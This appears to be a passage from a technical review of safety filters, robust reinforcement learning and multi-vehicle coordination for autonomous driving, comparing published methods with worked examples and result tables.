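In the car-following example, full braking satisfies the exact condition whenever h is at least zero, because h already includes the braking distances. Many filters use the plain distance to the other vehicle instead and limit only how much it may shrink in the next time step:

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1 - \lambda) \, h_k$$

Xu and colleagues explain how this can leave the car without any permitted action. For example, with λ = 0.2 and ten steps per second, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 10 m/s covers 1 metre per step, so the condition lets it hold its speed until the gap is 5 metres. But stopping from 10 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 metres. One step later, the gap is 4 metres and may shrink by only 0.8 metres, which requires a speed of 8 m/s. In one step, the brakes can slow the car only to 9.4 m/s. The filter is too permissive at first, so a crash is unavoidable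 by the time it intervenes.

Xu and colleagues tested five filters with one-step conditions on policies they had deliberately left unsafe. All five allowed collisions, between 0.25 and 1.22 per kilometre, compared with 1.39 without a filter. Every collision followed a step in which the filter permitted no action. One of the five used the vehicles' exact shapes and still allowed 0.61 collisions per kilometre. Collisions fell to zero when the filter instead checked that all vehicles could brake to a standstill after the proposed action. This rule always permits braking, so the car always has a permitted action.

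Sensor errors can also leave the filter with no permitted action. Suppose the true gap in the car-following example is 17 metres and the error swings from +5 to −5 metres. The reading drops from 22 to 12 metres, and the robust condition suddenly requires more braking than the car can deliver, although the car still has 5 metres to spare. The best the filter can then do is brake fully, which is safe here but harsher than necessary.

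### Corrections that ignore the route ahead

A filter that checks whether the car can still carry out an emergency manoeuvre may trigger that manoeuvre when the car doesn't need it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* on a simulated five-lane highway. The car's lane is clear, another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the backup manoeuvre is a change into the empty lane beyond that vehicle. When the other vehicle is close to blocking the manoeuvre, two of the tested filters carry it out while they still can, although driving straight on would have been safe.

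One of these filters, model predictive shielding, checks whether the car can follow its plan for one more step and then switch to the backup. If not, it switches immediately. The other, a backup control barrier function, adjusts the action so that the backup stays available. A third filter, called gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the car can follow its plan before a safe switch, up to six seconds here. Over five trials, gatekeeper left the planned control unchanged 100% of the time, compared with 67.5% for model predictive shielding and 60.8% for the barrier function.

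All three reached the goal on the highway, so the unnecessary lane changes did little harm there. In a second test, a robot had to pass through a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through it. With gatekeeper, the robot waited once in a side pocket and then reached the goal, but with the other two it kept retreating and never arrived. The controllers in both tests were hand-designed, not learned. Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on good forecasts, because it plans six seconds of driving plus a three-second backup and so needs traffic predictions nine seconds ahead.

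### Policies that rely on the filter

A filter corrects the action but leaves the policy unchanged. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the system alternates between the policy's proposals and the filter's corrections. This wastes time even if every correction is justified.

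Training with the filter in place lets the policy learn what the filter will do, but it can also make the policy depend on the filter. If the filter changes every proposed acceleration above −2 m/s² to exactly −2, all those proposals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to choose the safe action itself. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, does this with a barrier function that supervises throttle and brake.

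Xu and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the size of the correction. After this training, their policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre when driving without the filter, down from 0.89. With the filter on, the share of actions it changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. More vehicles reached their destinations than before, so the policies did not become safe by stopping. But Xu and colleagues did not train a version with the filter and no penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed.

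### What the guarantees assume

A barrier function keeps the car safe indefinitely if the car starts in a safe state, the model of its motion is accurate, other road users behave within the assumed limits, and a permitted action always exists. Any of these conditions can fail on the road. At a gap of 12 metres, the car in the example can just avoid a crash by braking fully. If rain cuts both cars' braking to 4 m/s², it needs 18 metres. A filter that still assumes 6 m/s² would classify gaps between 12 and 18 metres as safe, even though the car could no longer brake in time.

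Xu and colleagues' guarantee applies to a simplified vehicle model at the moments when the controller updates. It also requires every vehicle to cooperate and share its position and route without delay, so it does not cover human drivers or pedestrians.

Oh and colleagues prove a different guarantee, about performance. They consider a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. Such a filter leaves every safe policy available, so a policy trained through it can, in the long run, earn as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. The proof assumes that training starts in safe states, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the same filter stays on after training.

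This result uses the best safe policy as its benchmark, so an unprotected policy may still earn more reward by taking risks. The filter in the car-following example is also far from perfect in this sense, because with α = 0.5 it begins to restrict acceleration while h is still more than 30 metres. A perfect filter would do so only when h was about to reach zero.

In experiments with a simulated robot car, Oh and colleagues' stricter filter prevented every violation during training, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of unfiltered learning. Stopping was always safe in these experiments because the obstacles were fixed walls and pillars, but it may not be safe for a car in the middle of a junction.

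### Planning several steps ahead

A predictive safety filter plans a short sequence of actions that keeps every predicted state within the constraints and starts close to the action the policy proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) applies one to simulated drifting, in which the rear tyres slide while the car follows a curve. The learned policy chooses the curvature to follow and a value for the road's friction. The filter can adjust only the curvature, to keep the predicted path within 1.5 metres of the reference line. A separate controller then sets the steering and the driving force.

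The filter improved performance here. It cut the average sideways error by 26% and the average heading error by about 42% compared with the same learner without it, though errors in speed rose slightly. Early in training, however, the car drifted so far off the path that episodes ended early, despite large corrections from the filter. The filter's model assumes constant speed and rotation over its horizon, which is least accurate when an untrained policy is losing control.

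Learning the friction value made the car's speed, rotation and sliding angle more accurate, but this is weak evidence that the system can adapt to a slippery road. The policy picks whatever value improves its reward, and that value may also compensate for other errors in the tyre model. Zhou and colleagues' tests on new tracks changed the curves but not the friction. The filter's predictions don't use the friction value, so a better estimate of it can't make the filter's corrections less cautious.

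*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Rahmani, Körpe et al., 2026) combines learning with model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions, applies the first and then plans again. The learned policy sets only a target speed, and the controller plans the actions. If a predicted collision is too close in time, a planned slowdown replaces the target speed, but this reaction is not a constraint that rules out collisions.

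They compared the combination with each part alone at an intersection without traffic lights, using 1,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels. Each cell gives the success rate, then the collision rate.

| Traffic | Combined | Predictive control alone | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 94.8% / 5.2% | 89.4% / 10.5% | 83.4% / 5.9% |
| Moderate | 82.6% / 17.2% | 77.6% / 22.3% | 73.8% / 26.1% |
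| Heavy | 67.3% / 32.2% | 62.8% / 36.4% | 53.3% / 42.1% |

Rahmani and colleagues report 21% fewer collisions and 6.5% more successes, in relative terms, than predictive control alone. Over all three levels, collisions fell from 23.1% to 18.2% of episodes and successes rose from 76.6% to 81.6%. The collision rates are high partly because the other vehicles did not try to avoid the car.

The comparison provides little evidence about excessive caution, despite the paper's title. Predictive control alone timed out or left the road in at most 0.8% of episodes, so its problem was collisions rather than hesitation. The paper doesn't report crossing times or average speeds, which might reveal smaller delays. On a highway merge with heavy traffic, which the policy wasn't trained on, predictive control alone had a success rate of 87.8%, compared with 83.3% for the combination, so the learned target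 speeds evidently hurt performance there.

### A filter that adapts to uncertainty

Li and colleagues' method, RUDC, tightens or relaxes the barrier condition according to how unsure the policy is. Five networks each predict the distribution of future reward, and the policy maximises the average of the worst quarter of outcomes. The uncertainty σ combines the disagreement between the networks with the spread of outcomes within that worst quarter. The barrier condition then becomes

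$$\Delta h + \hat{w} + \delta(\sigma) + \lambda h \ge 0$$

Here Δh is the predicted change in h over one step, and ŵ is a learned correction for errors in that prediction. When σ is below the 95th percentile of its distribution, δ is positive and relaxes the condition. Above that percentile, δ is negative and tightens the condition, and beyond the 97.5th percentile it tightens it twice as steeply.

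The tests took place at a simulated four-lane intersection without traffic lights. One used random destinations and a standard density of 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the other used only left turns at 30 vehicles per kilometre. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules. The column for frozen episodes gives the paper's frozen rate ("FR"), the share of episodes that time out because the car has stopped or made too little progress. Apart from rounding, all remaining episodes were successes.

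| Method | Random: frozen | Random: violations | Random: speed (m/s) | Dense left turn: frozen | Dense left turn: violations | Dense left turn: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3.5% | 21.1% | 8.5 | 3.3% | 35.3% | 8.7 |
| Recovery RL | 42.0% | 15.0% | 6.5 | 47.3% | 15.8% | 5.4 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 0.0% | 11.5% | 8.7 | 1.9% | 16.5% | 8.4 |
| Fixed barrier | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.8 | 88.1% | 3.4% | 3.2 |
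| RUDC without barrier | 0.1% | 10.1% | 7.8 | 1.2% | 15.5% | 7.5 |
| RUDC-T | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.3 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| RUDC-E | 2.9% | 5.8% | 7.1 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 7.4 |

RUDC-T and RUDC-E calculate the barrier condition differently. The Unrolling Safety Layer corrects an action in small steps until its predicted safety cost is acceptable. Recovery RL uses a trained network to estimate the future safety cost of the driving policy's action, and switches to a second policy trained to reduce risk if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

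Recovery RL froze in nearly half of the episodes and still had more violations than RUDC. Its threshold may partly explain the freezing. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the safety cost starts to build up at a distance of 3 metres, and a single predicted step at about 2.5 metres is enough to exceed the threshold of 0.2. The second policy therefore probably took over in ordinary close traffic. A higher threshold might have produced fewer frozen cars but more crashes.

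With random destinations, RUDC-T had 5.6 percentage points fewer violations than RUDC without the adaptive barrier, but it had 3.1 points more frozen episodes and drove 6% slower. Across both versions and both tests, the rise in frozen episodes was 43% to 65% as large as the fall in violations. Success still rose every time, by 2 to 4 points. A designer who regards a stalled car as much less serious than a crash would accept this trade-off, though a car stalled in a junction is a hazard to others.

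### Does adapting reduce the cost or move it?

With random destinations, the adaptive RUDC-T had almost the same violation rate as the fixed barrier but froze in only 3.2% of episodes, compared with 86.2% for the fixed barrier. In dense traffic, RUDC-T had a violation rate of 7.9%, compared with 3.4% for the fixed barrier. The dense-traffic result still favours RUDC-T, because the fixed barrier completed only 8.5% of its trips and had about four times as many violations per completed trip.

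But the fixed barrier was a weak baseline. Li and colleagues chose the settings for one of its two versions by searching for the fewest violations, and selected the other in a similar way. A car that stays still scores very well on that measure. The cars in both versions also stood still during much of their training, so the underlying policies had little chance to learn how to cross.

The adaptive barrier is looser than the standard condition in roughly 95% of the situations used to set its thresholds. Some of its advantage may come just from being looser, so a fixed barrier with the same average strictness would have been a fairer comparison.

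Relaxing the condition also weakens the guarantee. When h is zero, a positive δ allows h to become negative, so the formula no longer keeps the car in the safe set. Li and colleagues say their method maintains safety guarantees, but these can hold only while the condition is at least as strict as the original. They acknowledge that they have not solved the problem that arises when no action is permitted.

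The car's gain in speed therefore depends on the uncertainty estimate. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, three crashed vehicles block the junction. The estimate rises sharply as the car approaches, so the filter tightens and the car passes slowly, as intended. However, σ measures uncertainty about future reward, not errors in the measured gap. If all five networks receive the same false distance, they could produce similar estimates and relax the barrier. The tests included unusual traffic but no sensor errors, so they don't rule this out.

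In the car-following example, a filter that assumes an error of 1 metre at a measured gap of 30 metres allows 14.5 m/s, compared with 12.5 m/s under a 5-metre margin. If the true error is 5 metres, the car should already be braking gently, at about 0.8 m/s², but the true gap is still 25 metres. At a measured gap of 10 metres, the same mistake leaves a true gap of only 5 metres and requires braking at about 2.7 m/s². Adapting the margin saves the largest share of speed at short gaps, where underestimating the error is also most dangerous.

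## Why can coordination between vehicles win back lost performance?

Robust training, safety limits and filters all depend on assumptions about what other road users might do. A car that assumes the worst of everyone passes up gaps it could safely have used. But most drivers slow down, move over or show where they are going. A car that can rely on this, or learn of it in time, has fewer possible behaviors to guard against.

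### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds perform worse when they ignore how pedestrians react. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's planner judges every path ahead unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists.

Planners usually predicted where each person would walk and then planned a path around the predictions. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 worked this way. A person's position is harder to predict further into the future, so the areas the planner has to avoid can grow until they block the way. Researchers therefore tried more accurate models of individual walkers, or capped the predicted uncertainty.

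Trautman and Krause argue that uncertain predictions have little to do with why robots freeze. Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows every person's path exactly, for example when people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder. In an invented example, two people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down a corridor 3 metres wide. Evenly spaced, they leave three gaps of about 67 centimetres. A robot that needs 1 metre can't use any of them, so it stops. If each person moved 17 centimetres towards the nearest wall, the middle gap would be wide enough. The exact forecast fails because it treats each path as fixed, whatever the robot does.

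Trautman and Krause address this by predicting the paths of the robot and the people together. Their model gives a high probability to combinations of paths in which everyone heads for a plausible goal and all keep clear of one another. The robot then follows its own path from such a combination. In one likely combination for the corridor, the two people move apart and the robot passes between them.

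Trautman tested this idea with a robot in a university dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so its extra caution did not make it safer. Very evasive paths can be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

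The robot gets through only if people step aside. A slow robot can usually stop if they don't, but a car that has started to turn across fast traffic may not be able to. In the invented left turn, suppose turning early leads to a crash with probability 0.01 if the oncoming driver does nothing, and never if the driver eases off. If at least 80% of drivers ease off, the crash probability is at most 0.002, and turning early scores at least 6 points, compared with 4 for holding back. If only half ease off, the crash probability is 0.005, and turning early scores 3. Turning early is therefore the robust choice only if the lowest plausible share of drivers who ease off is above 60%.

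### What a message is worth

A message from another vehicle can reduce the worst-case risk without any assumption about the average driver. The robust car on the left turn holds back because the crash probability might be as high as 0.01. If the oncoming car reports by radio that it is slowing down for the junction, this rules out the most dangerous possibilities, and the highest crash probability consistent with the message is 0.002.

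| | Nominal (q = 0.001) | Worst case without message (q = 0.01) | Worst case with message (q = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn early | 7 | −2 | 6 |
| Hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robust choice is now to turn early. The car's worst-case score rises from 4 to 6 and its nominal score from 4 to 7, so robustness no longer lowers nominal performance. The car still prepares for the worst case, but the message has shrunk the uncertainty set. Coordination and robust methods can therefore complement each other.

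A message doesn't help the car if it lowers the highest crash probability only to 0.005. The car still waits, because turning early would score 3 points in the worst case, while waiting scores 4. If 70% of oncoming cars send the useful message and the rest send none, the car turns early on 70% of its turns, and its average worst-case score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 points. All this assumes that the messages are true and arrive in time.

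### Messages, joint training and self-play

Researchers use the word "coordination" for several different arrangements. One is information sharing, in which vehicles transmit their observations or planned movements, and roadside sensors may transmit observations too. Even if each car learned to drive independently, these messages reduce its uncertainty on the road.

In joint training, several cars learn at the same time in one simulator. They adapt to one another and can develop shared habits, such as which car goes first at a merge. They may or may not exchange messages after training.

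In self-play, a policy trains in traffic with copies of itself, sometimes including older versions or copies with other driving styles. The other cars react to it, so it learns how traffic responds to its actions. It needs no radio because it can observe the other cars' movements.

When cars learn together, the rules of the environment seem to each car to keep changing, a difficulty that does not arise when one car learns alone. For example, an early turn may be safe in one week of training because the other cars brake for it, but dangerous a week later because they have learned to brake less.

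A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. Each car has a policy that chooses its action $a_i$ from its own observation $o_i$. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. During training, the critic can use the full state s and the actions of all n cars:

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i) \qquad\qquad Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

Since the critic's input includes the other cars' actions, its estimate can reflect whether a turn went well only because another car braked. After training, the designer removes the critic and each car drives with its policy alone, so it no longer needs the complete view that only a simulator can provide.

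### Nine drivers at a merge

*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) compares joint training with training alone, without radio communication between vehicles. A car on a ramp has to merge into a lane with four vehicles ahead of it and four behind. In joint training, all nine vehicles use the same policy network, each with its own observations. They earn rewards for staying near 15 metres per second, accelerating gently and keeping clear of one another.

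Training maximises a single function Φ, called a potential. If a car changes its own policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep theirs, written $\pi_{-i}$, the potential should change by exactly as much as that car's return:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

The policies that maximize Φ form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no car can improve its return by changing only its own policy. Yan and Liu give conditions under which such a potential exists, including that two cars receive the same penalty for coming too close to each other. However, their proof also assumes that the other cars' paths stay the same when one car changes its policy. That assumption is hard to reconcile with policies that respond to the vehicles ahead and behind, so the guarantee is doubtful for this kind of traffic, though the test results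 don't depend on the guarantee.

The driver trained alone had the same reward. The cars around it followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. Yan and Liu then tested both drivers in 500 simulated scenarios for each of three kinds of traffic, and in 100 scenarios recorded on a real highway.

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions: joint | Collisions: alone | Speed: joint (m/s) | Speed: alone (m/s) |
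|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained cars | 0% | 0% | 11.03 | 12.05 |
| IDM cars | 0% | 0% | 5.71 | 9.73 |
| Cars at constant speed | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.84 | 2.10 |
| Recorded human traffic | 0% | 3.6% | 7.06 | 6.81 |

In recorded traffic, the jointly trained driver was safer, slightly faster and much smoother. However, the human drivers in the same recordings averaged 7.89 metres per second without a collision. A hundred scenarios are too few to rule out occasional crashes.

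In simulated traffic, the jointly trained driver was slower than the driver trained alone every time, by 41% among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The jointly trained driver's speed nearly doubled when its neighbours were jointly trained too, but the driver trained alone also went 24% faster among those neighbours than among IDM cars. The gain in speed at this merge therefore came mainly from having cooperative neighbours.

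Joint training gave practically no extra protection against collisions when the surrounding cars held a constant speed and did not react to anything. The two drivers crashed in 15.4 and 15.6 of 500 scenarios on average.

### Roadside sensors and weak baselines

Some coordination systems also give the car a better view of the road, which makes it harder to tell what coordination itself contributes. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, a roadside unit uses elevated laser sensors to observe an intersection without traffic lights. It calculates throttle, braking and steering for up to three cars and radios the commands to them, so driving is centralised as well as training.

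The unit has separate policies for turning left, turning right and going straight. They were first trained on recordings of real intersections and then trained together in the CARLA simulator. Each test scene had five vehicles and up to three pedestrians, and CARLA's traffic software drove the vehicles the unit did not control. The comparison system was Autoware, the open-source software that drove very cautiously in Liu and colleagues' left-turn tests.

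| Controller | Cars controlled | Failures | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside unit | 1 | 0.01% | 5.52 |
| Roadside unit | 2 | 0.03% | 5.49 |
| Roadside unit | 3 | 0.02% | 5.25 |
| Autoware | 1 | 5.31% | 5.77 |

With 10,000 test episodes per row, the unit failed between one and three times and Autoware about 531 times. But the unit had its lowest failure rate with a single car, when there was no other controlled car to coordinate with, so coordination can't explain the difference. The view from above and the choice of baseline probably each explain part of it, since the unit's policies were trained at this intersection while Autoware is general-purpose software.

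The average crossing time was 5% shorter with three controlled cars than with one. Coordination may explain the difference, but the comparison is uncertain because the two averages may cover different manoeuvres and because better controllers replaced CARLA's software in two of the cars.

The earlier paper *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested the value of messages more directly, by switching them off. Its method combined joint training with a limit on safety cost and a safety filter based on control barrier functions. Each car's reward was a weighted sum of all the cars' speeds, so a car could gain by letting another one through. In one scenario, three connected cars cross an intersection while a hazard vehicle runs a red light. In another, five connected cars drive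 in dense highway traffic when a vehicle brakes suddenly. The table gives the share of test runs without a collision.

| Scenario | Safety filter | With communication | Without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | No | 20% | 20% |
| Intersection | Yes | 94% | 44% |
| Dense highway | No | 0% | 0% |
| Dense highway | Yes | 78% | 48% |

Communication made a large difference, but only with the filter. The filter checks each action against the vehicles the car has information about, so it can't account for a hidden car running a red light until a message reveals it. On the highway, the messages also included other cars' planned lane changes. Without the filter, the policies crashed so often that better information could hardly have helped.

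These figures probably overstate the benefit of messages between cars. The shared data also included readings from roadside sensors, as in Yu and colleagues' system. In addition, Zhang and colleagues appear to have removed communication only for the tests, so the policies had to drive without information they had learned to use. Policies trained without messages might have kept larger margins and crashed less.

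### The choice of training partners

Cars that learn together may coordinate well only with one another. The clearest evidence comes from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), which trained small quadrotor drones to race through gates at up to 22 metres per second.

One group of four drone-racing policies, trained together in the same races, avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on compatible racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. The policies had learned how their partners flew, which did not help against other opponents.

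The most successful method, league play, varied the opponents. In 75% of cases they were earlier versions of the policy. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, some of which had trained alone and ignored other drones. In 64,000 simulated races with four drones, league play had the highest completion rate and an average lap time of 4.96 seconds. That was only 0.6% longer than the 4.93 seconds averaged by policies trained alone, which crashed in most races. In other tests, with up to eight copies of the same policy racing together, league play had an average crash rate of 23.3%, compared with 78.0% for policies trained alone.

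The baseline exaggerates the benefit of learning together, because the policies trained alone had no information about their opponents' positions. Four copies of such a policy took the same line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Drones that trained only against their own earlier versions, but could see their opponents, are a fairer comparison. They completed about 80% of each race on average across the 64,000 mixed races, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. League play improved on both figures, so the variety of opponents evidently helped.

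League play also worked with real drones. In four races, three trained drones competed against a champion human pilot. The drones completed 92% of the race on average, and the pilot completed 58%. A motion-capture system gave the drones every competitor's position and speed, which a car on the road would have to get from its own sensors or from messages.

### Self-play on a large scale

In driving research, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) produced variety in a different way. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes their simulator, Gigaflow, in which one policy controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Up to 150 of them share a map. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

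All road users share a policy network but differ in their goals, sizes and driving styles. The simulator gives each one random reward weights for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each receives only its own weights, so the policy learns to cope with many kinds of driver. This resembles training over an uncertainty set, except that it maximises the average return rather than the worst-case return.

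The policy learned to negotiate without messages. In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. In another test, the policy turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when it did not. In the invented left-turn example, seeing the other car yield would shrink the uncertainty set as a message would, though usually later.

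The policy beat the best earlier results on three public benchmarks, one in CARLA and two based on recorded traffic, without any human driving data. On one of these benchmarks, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In the others, either the scenario started with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian, or a simulated driver made a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car.

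They also report an average of 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But in the simulated traffic, the same policy controlled everyone, and every driver's settings gave priority to safety. The simulated figure therefore shows how well these drivers coordinate with one another, but it is weak evidence of how they would manage among people.

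The policy also receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly, with some noise, so it does not have to find them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns sensor data into a planned path.

### Learning human conventions

Driving policies trained only with copies of themselves may develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. To address this, it rewards the policy for driving as a large model of human behaviour would.

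Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, achieve something similar with very little data. They first train a network τ to imitate between ten minutes and 30 hours of recorded human driving. They then train the driving policy π by self-play and penalise it for departing from the imitation:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big) \right]$$

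Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from those of the imitation policy for the same observation o, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

They tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes, where the other road users repeated their original movements and never gave way. The last column gives collisions in traffic where every vehicle runs the same policy.

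| Training | Success | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| With 30 minutes of human data | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| With 3 hours of human data | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. More cars left the road, so the overall success rate hardly changed. But the remaining at-fault collisions were less severe, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without human data.

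The safer policies, which were trained with human data, were also slower, taking 64 steps on average to finish an episode (about 6.4 seconds), compared with 38 (3.8 seconds) for self-play alone. Policies trained by self-play alone squeezed through narrow gaps and drove very fast, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. The policies with human data kept longer distances, yielded at intersections and matched the recorded drivers' pace much more closely. Much of the speed they lost was therefore beyond what human drivers had used in the same scenes.

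Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies alone against the recorded traffic. When tested in that traffic, these policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than any self-play policy. When driving among copies of themselves, they collided in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes, several times as often as the self-play policies trained with at least 30 minutes of human data. As with the drones, each policy did best with the kind of partner it had trained with. Neither test included human drivers who could react to the car, so it remains unclear which kind of training would work better on a real road.

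## What do coordination and robust methods achieve together when messages or drivers fail?

A message from an oncoming car lets a cautious driver turn early because it rules out the most dangerous possibilities. If the message is wrong, turning early can expose the driver to a danger that waiting would have avoided. Several research groups have therefore combined coordination with robust training and safety filters, so that a car can use help from others without relying fully on it.

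### How coordination breaks down

Messages can arrive late. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres in 200 milliseconds, so a position received after that delay is 3 metres out. The receiver can correct most of this error if the message includes the sender's speed and the time of sending. If the sender braked at 6 m/s² immediately after sending the message, the corrected position would be only 12 centimetres out after 200 milliseconds, but 3 metres out after a full second. The correction also doesn't help if the sender has since abandoned a lane change it had announced.

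Shared positions can also be wrong. Suppose two connected cars approach a junction and follow the rule that the nearer one goes first. Car A is 20 metres away and car B is 23 metres away. If B receives a position for A that is 5 metres too far back, B treats A as 25 metres away and goes. A also goes, because it is nearer. The cars could guard against such errors by going first only with a lead of more than 5 metres, but then neither would go here, and both would wait until another rule decided which went first.

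Unconnected vehicles send no messages, so a connected car can't assume the road is empty when it receives none. Drivers may also ignore the conventions that coordinated cars rely on, for example by running a red light.

### A message that is right nine times in ten

In the hypothetical left-turn example, turning early scores 7 points if the crash probability is 0.001 and −2 if it is 0.01, while holding back always scores 4. Suppose every oncoming car reports that it is slowing down, but only 90% of the reports are true. The crash probability is 0.001 if the report is true and 0.01 if it is false.

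| What the car does | Average score | Crashes per 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every message | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−2) = 6.1 | 19 |
| Always holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Trusts true messages, holds back on false ones | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7 | 9 |

False messages make up a tenth of the total but lead to more than half of the crashes. A strictly robust car assumes any message could be false, so it holds back every time, as a car with no radio would.

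The score of 6.7 assumes that the car detects every false message and never rejects a true one. If it detects a share d of the false messages and wrongly rejects a share f of the true ones, its average score is

$$6.1 + 0.6\,d - 2.7\,f$$

A car that detects every false message but also rejects more than about 22% of the true ones does worse than a car that trusts every message. Detection is also hardest where messages are most useful, such as when the sender is behind a truck and the car cannot check the message against its own sensors.

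Tested driving systems mostly avoid this sorting problem by assuming that errors and delays in shared information are limited, and keeping enough margin to cover them.

### Wrong positions and red-light runners

*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) describes Safe-RMM, an early system of this kind. Each connected car has a jointly trained policy that chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or keeping its lane at a given throttle setting. A model predictive controller then plans the steering and acceleration.

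The policy has two sources of caution. Besides the usual critic, a second network estimates the return the car would get if errors in its observations led it to choose badly. Training favours actions for which

$$\hat{A} + \kappa \, \underline{Q}$$

is high, where $\hat{A}$ is the action's ordinary advantage over the policy's average behaviour and $\underline{Q}$ is the worst-case estimate. The weight κ balances the two, much like the weight in Xu and Mannor's compromise between nominal and worst-case performance. A further term discourages the policy from changing its action in states where small errors matter most. Training itself involves no simulated errors.

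The controller adds a robust barrier condition. It keeps other vehicles outside an ellipse around the car:

$$\frac{\Delta x^2}{(a v)^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{(b v)^2} - 1 \ge 0$$

Δx and Δy are the distances to the other vehicle in the two directions, v is the car's speed, and a and b set the ellipse's shape. Doubling the speed doubles the ellipse's length and width. As in the car-following example, the robust version allows for a fixed error in the reported position.

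Zhang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA. At an intersection, three connected cars cross while two unconnected cars run the red light at about 10 metres per second. On a highway, three connected cars follow three unconnected cars, one of which brakes suddenly. Some tests used accurate observations. Others added random errors of up to 3 metres, or persistent errors of 3.5 to 5.5 metres that affected either certain vehicles for a whole episode or all vehicles for part of an episode.

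The table covers 200 episodes per method and scenario, 50 of them without errors. The return counts only speed and progress. Each pair gives the average return without errors, then with errors.

| Method | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: return | Highway: collisions | Highway: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RMM | 0 | 162.9 → 161.8 | 0 | 162.0 → 165.9 |
| Safe-RMM without worst-case estimate | 0 | 157.9 → 155.8 | 0 | 161.3 → 166.8 |
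| Simple controller with filter | 7 | 65.7 → 64.8 | 5 | 56.8 → 58.3 |
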